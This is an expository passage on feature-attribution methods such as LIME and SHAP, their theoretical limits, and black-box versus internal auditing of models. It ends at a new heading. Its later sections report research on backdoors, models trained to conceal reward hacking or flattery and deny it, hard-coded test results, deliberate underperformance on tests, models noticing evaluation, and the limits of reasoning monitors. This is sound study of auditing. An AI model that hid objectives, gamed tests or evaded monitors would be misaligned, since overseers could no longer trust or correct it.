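Lundberg and Lee's three properties are local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means the values add up to the prediction. Missingness means a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, the value assigned to that feature does not go down. They point out that LIME, with its usual settings, can violate local accuracy or consistency.

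Game theorists usually derive the Shapley value from a different list of axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examine these axioms one by one in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Symmetry requires equal values for two players who always add the same amount, and the dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires that a player's values in two separate games add up to the player's value in the combined game. Kumar and colleagues consider additivity the weak point, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for a model that is not itself a sum.

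They give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets one third of it. The expected product stays at zero until all three values are fixed, so the last feature added gets all the credit, and each feature is last in a third of the orders. The equal split is defensible, since replacing any one value with its average would bring the output to zero. But it does not show a user that one value is a hundred times larger than another.

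### Kernel SHAP

With 30 features, the formula runs over more than a billion combinations. Kernel SHAP, the version that needs only query access, estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, but it weights the altered copies differently. A copy that keeps *k* of the *M* features gets the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. These weights are highest for copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily as more pieces are removed. The complete and empty inputs have infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact for both. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights over all combinations returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the combinations,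 so the result has random error, but it needed fewer queries than earlier methods that estimated each feature separately.

### A feature cannot simply be missing

One can delete a word from a sentence, but a model that expects a patient's age still needs a number for it. SHAP substitutes values from other data and averages the model's outputs, so the result depends on which values it uses.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a very small example. A model receives two features and outputs the first, *x*<sub>1</sub>. In the data, *x*<sub>2</sub> is always a copy of *x*<sub>1</sub>, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the results are as follows:

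| | Missing feature filled in independently | Missing feature filled in from matching data |
|---|---|---|
| Output knowing neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output knowing only *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| Output knowing only *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of *x*<sub>1</sub>** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of *x*<sub>2</sub>** | **0** | **0.25** |

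Only the third row of outputs differs. If SHAP holds *x*<sub>2</sub> at 1 and draws *x*<sub>1</sub> from all the data, *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 half of the time. If it draws *x*<sub>1</sub> only from cases where *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> is always 1, so knowing *x*<sub>2</sub> seems to raise the output. Researchers call the values in the middle column interventional and those in the last column conditional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes the choice between them as often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution.

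Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP approximates them by filling in missing features independently of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. They distinguish a real person's features from the numbers a user types into the program. Age and blood pressure rise together in people, but a user can change the typed age without changing the blood pressure. The typed numbers cause the output, and interventional values measure what happens when some of them change. Computing these values requires no knowledge of how age affects blood pressure in people.

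Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they preferred conditional values for risk management because filling in inputs independently tests the model on combinations that never occur.

### True to the model or to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so interventional values gave it no credit. Conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use. Crediting BMI misdescribes the model, but conditional values could alert an auditor when a model relies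 on stand-ins for a feature, such as race, that its designers left out.

In another experiment, they predicted loan defaults and let imaginary applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional values chose the features. That result was nearly certain in advance, because for a linear model an interventional value is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

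$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

This is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature returns to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional values measure but gives little independent evidence that they are better.

Conditional values did better than interventional values at finding the genes behind a simulated drug response. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended only on 40 of them, chosen at random. They then trained a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values shared the credit with the dropped genes and so recovered more of the 40. The model in this test was only a means of learning about the genes; interventional values are better for explaining the model itself, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues also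 conclude. Later work, such as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), tries to report the influence of the model and of the correlations together.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values require estimating how the features vary together in every combination, which can be harder to get right than the original model. They also depend on which columns the analyst lists. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a steady job and savings, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have savings. For an applicant with both, each feature gets a conditional value of 0.375. If the data also contain a copy of the savings column, the job's value rises to 0.417, and savings and its copy get 0.167 each. Two auditors who list different columns would therefore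 report different results, even though the model's outputs are the same.

### Queries unlike any real input

Interventional values avoid that problem but depend on the model's outputs for inputs that cannot occur. In Janzing and colleagues' example, *x*<sub>2</sub> is always a copy of *x*<sub>1</sub>, but independent filling still creates the input (1, 0). Suppose we change the model's output for that input only, to 10. No real user would notice, but the interventional values for (1, 1) would change from 0.5 and 0 to 2.75 and −2.25, while the conditional values would stay at 0.25 each.

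Real data contain many such constraints. Kumar and colleagues describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in that column independently can produce a row containing 2, 3 and 1, where the last value should be 6. The model wasn't trained on such rows, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary, and the explanation partly reflects those outputs. LIME's altered copies have the same weakness, since few real photographs contain grey patches. Kumar and colleagues also note that someone can hide a model's bias from methods that depend on such queries.

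*Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a proposed compromise, which is to fill in features independently but keep only the combinations that resemble real data. Recognising those combinations again requires a model of the data.

### Why attribution can be no better than guessing

Even when the features are independent, a positive Shapley value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example score 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 scores 2, so *x* gets a Shapley value of +2, but any change in *x* would lower the score.

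Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a white-box method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the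 real one.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave in a given way inside the neighbourhood and follow various piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

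Now suppose the user wants to distinguish models that behave in one way near the input, such as rising, from models that behave in another way, such as falling. The user may apply any rule to the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of recognising a rising model and sensitivity its lowest probability of recognising a falling one. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

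A coin toss scores 50% on both, and always answering "falling" scores 0% on one and 100% on the other. No rule based on the attribution can improve on that trade-off.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the attribution to equal the output minus the average output. A model that is rising at the input and one that is falling there can have the same output at that point, and their behaviour elsewhere can give them the same average. Their attributions are then equal, so the user cannot tell from the attribution whether the model is rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that with more features, too, changing a model far from the input can give a feature any desired attribution.

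This is a worst-case result. Every rule fails for some models, but SHAP could still do better than a coin toss on the models people actually train. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, the values are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, and found that for a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the models.

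They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of them tables on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image collections. For 20 inputs per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had indicated the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tables, methods based on the gradient at the input and a non-default version of LIME that used small random changes to the input were sometimes much better, probably because they measure how the model behaves near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing, though the test was severe because each feature was a single pixel.

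### Asking the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, one can change it at random within the chosen range and see whether the output moves. If the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε within a range δ after *n* queries is

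$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

If *L* is 1, the effect is 1% and the range is 5%, five queries have about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when several features may matter only in combination. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

That is a lot of queries for one question, but the paper's SHAP estimates for tables, which used 500 feature combinations and 100 background samples, could need up to 50,000 queries per input. A more serious problem is that someone with only query access usually doesn't know *L*. If the output can jump sharply within a very small range, random queries may miss the jump.

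*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, showing that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead.

### Credit for irrelevant features

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that even when Shapley values are exact, a feature relevant to a prediction can have a value of zero while an irrelevant one has a value above zero. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed.

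Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features. The features are independent, so it makes no difference whether SHAP fills them in independently or from matching data:

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1. Yet for the input (1, 1), *x*<sub>1</sub> gets a Shapley value of 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Fixing *x*<sub>1</sub> first raises the average by 0.25, to 1, but fixing *x*<sub>1</sub> after *x*<sub>2</sub> lowers the average by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel.

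A defender of SHAP could reply that the values divide up the difference between this output and the average, and that *x*<sub>2</sub> does affect the average. But most people who read that a feature has zero importance will conclude that it played no part in the prediction, and in this case *x*<sub>1</sub> determined the prediction.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) constructs similar examples for yes-or-no classifiers with arbitrarily many features and for models with smooth outputs. These constructions prove that such models exist, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in models trained on real data.

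*Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output. In the strictest version, a set of features scores 1 if fixing their values guarantees a similar output and 0 otherwise. In the example, *x*<sub>1</sub> gets 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets 0, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that irrelevant features always get zero. But a guarantee covers every possible input, so a limited number of queries cannot establish it for a large model. Even with full access, computing these scores is NP-hard (no fast method is known) for some models whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute.

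Another version needs less computation. It uses the share of inputs with a similar output and runs on the existing SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees from earlier work on the problem. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the new version did so for none. But the new version isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem in general, because it turns every model into a yes-or-no classifier, and the problem can occur in those too.

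### Giving combinations their own share

Many of these difficulties come from forcing a model's interactions into one number per feature. Shapley interaction values also assign numbers to combinations of features. For "This is not bad", the most detailed version starts from 0.5, adds −0.1 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", and adds 0.9 for the two together, which reproduces all four outputs exactly. The ordinary Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.05 split the 0.9 equally between the words, which hides that each word lowers the output by itself.

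Ten features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950, so a complete account of feature combinations soon becomes so long that it is as hard to read as the model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lets the user choose the level of detail, from single features up to all combinations. Its method applies to a version of Shapley values that measures causal effects and needs a causal model of the data.

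Modeling interactions also helps to estimate ordinary Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to Kernel SHAP's regression, which makes the estimates more accurate. It also explains why it works so well to query each chosen set of features together with its complement, as some users already do. It proves that this pairing accounts for all interactions between two features without extra computation. With 60 or more features, the regression can include only a few of the possible three-way terms, and the improvement is smaller. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses decision trees to select the most important interactions and keeps only components of odd order, since the even ones do not affect Shapley values. It reports the most accurate estimates so far when users can make many queries. Better estimates reduce the random error, but they do not settle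 how to fill in a missing feature or what the exact values mean.

### Mistaking the model for the world

A SHAP value describes a model, but users often read it as a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, researchers drew conclusions about the data from these explanations, such as which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

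Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. The relationships were linear, which should have made the task easy, but the explanations often did not match the true effects. Sometimes they were even wrong about whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome, and they got worse as the number of features grew.

The formula for linear models shows one reason. Suppose each extra bedroom adds $10,000 to a house's predicted price and the average house has three bedrooms. A house with two gets a SHAP value of −$10,000 for bedrooms, although bedrooms raise the price. Dividing that value by the house's difference from the average, −1, gives the correct effect of $10,000 per bedroom. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped in general but did not remove the problem, because the model itself may have learned the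 data imperfectly or split an effect between correlated features. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and testing those by other means.

The same mistake can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose a blood test measures a sign of disease plus an error from the machine, and a second column records that error. The best model subtracts the second column from the first. SHAP correctly credits the second column with affecting the model's output, but the machine's error has nothing to do with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, Integrated Gradients and both interventional and conditional SHAP give importance to suppressors. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires knowledge of how they cause one another.

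Users can also draw wrong conclusions about a model from its Shapley values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees a plot in which the SHAP value for age rises with age. The doctor can't safely infer that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient at an older age. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the prediction depends on the total. The inference is safe only for a model that adds up separate effects.

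Training in data science does not prevent such errors. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

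## Same answers, different computation

A model-agnostic method only queries a model's outputs, so if two models produce the same outputs by different steps, it will explain both in the same way. It therefore can't establish which steps a model took. Careful users can avoid many of the mistakes that people make with LIME and SHAP, such as reading a feature's value as a fact about the world, but they can't avoid this limit.

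### Exclusive-or, built twice

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that either input is 1 but not both. Another is to subtract one input from the other and keep only the size of the difference. Each fits into a neural network with two hidden units:

$$\text{counting network: } r(x_1+x_2)-2\,r(x_1+x_2-1)$$

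$$\text{difference network: } r(x_1-x_2)+r(x_2-x_1)$$

Here *r*(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that many real networks use. In the counting network, one unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the other is active only when both are.

| Input | Counting network: units | Output | Difference network: units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
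| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Suppose SHAP explains the output for (1, 0), using background data in which all four inputs are equally common. The average output is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when only one of the two features is known. It rises to 1 when both are known, so the feature added last is credited with the whole 0.5 increase. Each feature comes last in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The calculation uses only the outputs, so the values are the same for both networks.

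A decision tree like TREPAN's has the same problem. It would test *x*<sub>1</sub> and then *x*<sub>2</sub> and match both networks on every input, so its fidelity would be 100% even though neither network contains those tests.

The same reasoning covers every model-agnostic method. Such a method sends the model an input and uses the output to choose the next input. If two models give the same output for every input, the method gets the same first output from both, so it sends both the same second input, and so on. It ends with identical records and must produce the same explanation for both models, even with more queries or a cleverer auditor. A method that picks its inputs at random will also produce the same explanation if it draws the same random numbers for both.

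However, the argument holds only if the two models give the same output on every input the method can send. If the two small networks also accept fractions, the input (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes them, because the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. An auditor who already suspected these two designs could rule one out with a single query. Queries can therefore provide evidence about mechanism when someone has a list of candidate mechanisms whose outputs differ on some input.

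### Clocks and pizzas

Trained networks also reach the same answers by different steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58, just as 8 + 6 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. Two of the networks answered every sum correctly, and both represented the numbers as points on circles, but they used those points differently.

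One network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2. Networks have no built-in operation for adding angles, but they can get the same result from the points' coordinates with a formula from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

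This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and the network's attention mechanism can do that.

The other network used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies at 30°, exactly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network finds the line nearest the midpoint, much like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices a piece of pepperoni is on. It can do this with averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily.

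The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

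For a single circle, the two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so unless it is zero, it doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

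### How the two networks were told apart

Zhong and colleagues used three main tests:

| Test | Access it needs | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | Internal | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | Output scores | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three strongest circles | Internal | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures whether a small shift in the first number's point affects a score in the same way as an equal shift in the second number's point. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint, so the two shifts should have the same effect. Distance irrelevance is the typical variation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by that score's variation among all pairs. A low value means the score depends strongly on the difference, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula implies.

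In the third test, the researchers removed all but a few circles from the stored points and examined the errors. With a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

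These two networks give the same answers but different output scores, so they are not a perfect example of equal functions. Anyone who can read the scores can calculate distance irrelevance. An outsider who saw only the sums could not tell the networks apart. With the scores for all 3,481 pairs, they could notice the pattern, but they would need the Pizza formula to know what it meant. Zhong and colleagues worked out that formula with the help of the networks' internal points and gradients. A final step that rescaled the scores for each pair to a standard size could also remove the pattern without changing any answers.

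Other algorithms also reached perfect accuracy. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, stored the numbers on circles. Among those with circles, whether a network used Clock or Pizza depended on its width and on how strongly it could use attention.

Whether two networks compute "differently" also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both Clock and Pizza networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows how to identify a number from several partial clues, as when the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number below 15. In a Pizza network, one group of neurons responded strongly to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer, and other groups with different spacings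 supply the remaining information. At this level, Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. Anyone who claims that an explanation matches a model's internal steps should therefore specify the level of detail at which it does.

### Carrying the one

A language model can also describe its own reasoning in words, but the description is another output, so it doesn't avoid the problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such description from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with the model's internal activity.

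Their method replaces part of the network with a more readable imitation made of 30 million components called features. Each feature is active only in certain contexts, and people can often recognise what those contexts have in common. For a given prompt, the method traces which features activate which others on the way to the output.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used two parallel paths to answer the prompt 36 + 59. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

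Claude's explanations of its arithmetic don't match how it computes the answers, and researchers attribute this to how it learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do arithmetic through weight adjustments that reduced its errors. Nothing required the explanations to match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already raised this concern about models that learn to write justifications.

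Claude's account is still useful for predicting its answers, since carrying the 1 also leads to 95. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that language models' explanations helped others predict their behaviour. But the two procedures can go wrong in different ways. If the rough estimate had been 90 instead of 92, 85 and 95 would have been equally close, and carrying the 1 never involves choosing between them. Someone who believed Claude's account would look for the mistake in the carrying step instead of the estimate.

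The evidence for the parallel paths includes experiments on the original model. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature helps to determine the last digit.

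This account of the addition is incomplete. The imitation doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. The imitation is itself a surrogate, although it is fitted to the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

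### When the outputs are enough

Many people who ask for an explanation don't need to know how the model computed its answer. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. A regulator may want to know whether changing only the applicant's recorded sex would change the decision. Querying the lender's model answers both questions directly, and it makes no difference to the applicant whether the model counts or subtracts.

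*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit of an AI system. Queries give concrete, faithful evidence of how the particular system behaves in practice, whereas an analysis of the weights has to be checked against behaviour before anyone can rely on it. Query access also carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and it is enough for some demanding work, such as the search for planted flaws in stroke-prediction models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026).

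A common objection is that a model can pass tests for discrimination and still be biased in its reasoning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and adds that developers who know the tests can adjust the outputs for the test cases alone. Such a bias would harm nobody if it never changed the output for any possible person. The objection is convincing because tests cover only some inputs, and an unfair rule that has no effect on the test cases may still affect other people.

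Some rules also require explanations to do more than predict behaviour correctly. Casper and colleagues cite a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says an accurate explanation should reflect the reason for an output or the process that produced it. Queries alone can't guarantee an account of that process, because two models can give the same answers through different computations.

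### Inputs that nobody tried

Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a closed model without further assumptions. There are too many possible inputs. Even if every pixel of the small digit images were either black or white, there would be about 10<sup>77</sup> different images.

Random testing finds common failures but often misses rare ones. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 inputs. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a model so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a particular trigger. Random tests are almost useless for finding one because they would have to include the trigger by chance.

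White-box access helps guide the search because gradients show which small changes to an input would push the output in a given direction. Hoffmann and colleagues' attack on ProtoPNet relied on gradients. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on open models, then trying the results on the closed ones.

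Internal evidence can also give stronger support than queries for the claim that a failure will not occur. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries can turn up examples of this, but failing to find any proves little. Suppose the auditor trains a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity after the user has mentioned them, and the classifier does no better than chance. This would be stronger evidence that the model's answers don't depend on the user's politics. It would not be proof, since the information might be there in a form that the classifier can't detect.

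They also recommend access to documentation and training data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, an auditor who knew that half the species had heavily compressed photographs would have known what to test.

### Repairing a model

Two models with the same outputs can need different changes to their weights to produce the same new behavior, and the outputs alone don't show which changes will work. Suppose the exclusive-or networks should now give 1 for the input (1, 1). In the counting network, the designers only have to change the 2 in front of the second unit to a 1. In the difference network, they have to change the earlier weights. Changing only the last layer can't work, because both hidden units are 0 for (1, 1) and for (0, 0), and (0, 0) should still give 0.

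Language models present the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model may refuse to give dangerous instructions because it cannot produce them, because training has suppressed the ability, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only query access cannot study such a filter separately from the model. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Those models must have largely retained the ability even though they refused. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test for this before release.

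When a failure is found through queries alone, the main remedy is to train the model on the examples where it failed. This may correct its answers on those examples without removing the cause. Casper and colleagues argue that finding the cause inside the model allows more precise repairs, but they acknowledge that methods for doing this are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

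### Auditing games

Researchers can test whether internal access helps by hiding a flaw in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025 with a language model trained to pursue and conceal an objective. The objective was reward hacking, or getting a high score in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. Four teams had different kinds of access to the model, and three found the objective. Four results are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

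In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

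The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. It did best with tools that still used only inputs and outputs, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts, such as the beginning of a text for the audited model to continue without the usual chat format. The best of these tools raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two similar ones reached 53.2% and 51.6%. No white-box tool did as well. One that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have.

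White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents describing the hidden behaviour and the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. With the stronger method, the tools made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results suggest that more access doesn't automatically make an audit better. Often the auditing agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool picked up internal features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such tools better.

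However, the benchmark does not test the equal-function argument, because the agent only had to name a behaviour, which appears in outputs if someone finds the right prompt. It did not have to describe the steps that produced the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another auditing game, in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

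### How reliable internal tools are now

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break neural networks down into understandable components and describe how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team has shifted toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

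The shift is partly because outputs may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text. One language model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and another tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes detected that it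 was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. But training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could help to recover the numbers and still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

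Some researchers have remained ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and design faults in an early image network. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary design improvements, at least 99% were. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't fully explain a network's computation. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both store numbers on circles but then use them differently.

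## Auditing stroke-prediction models through queries alone

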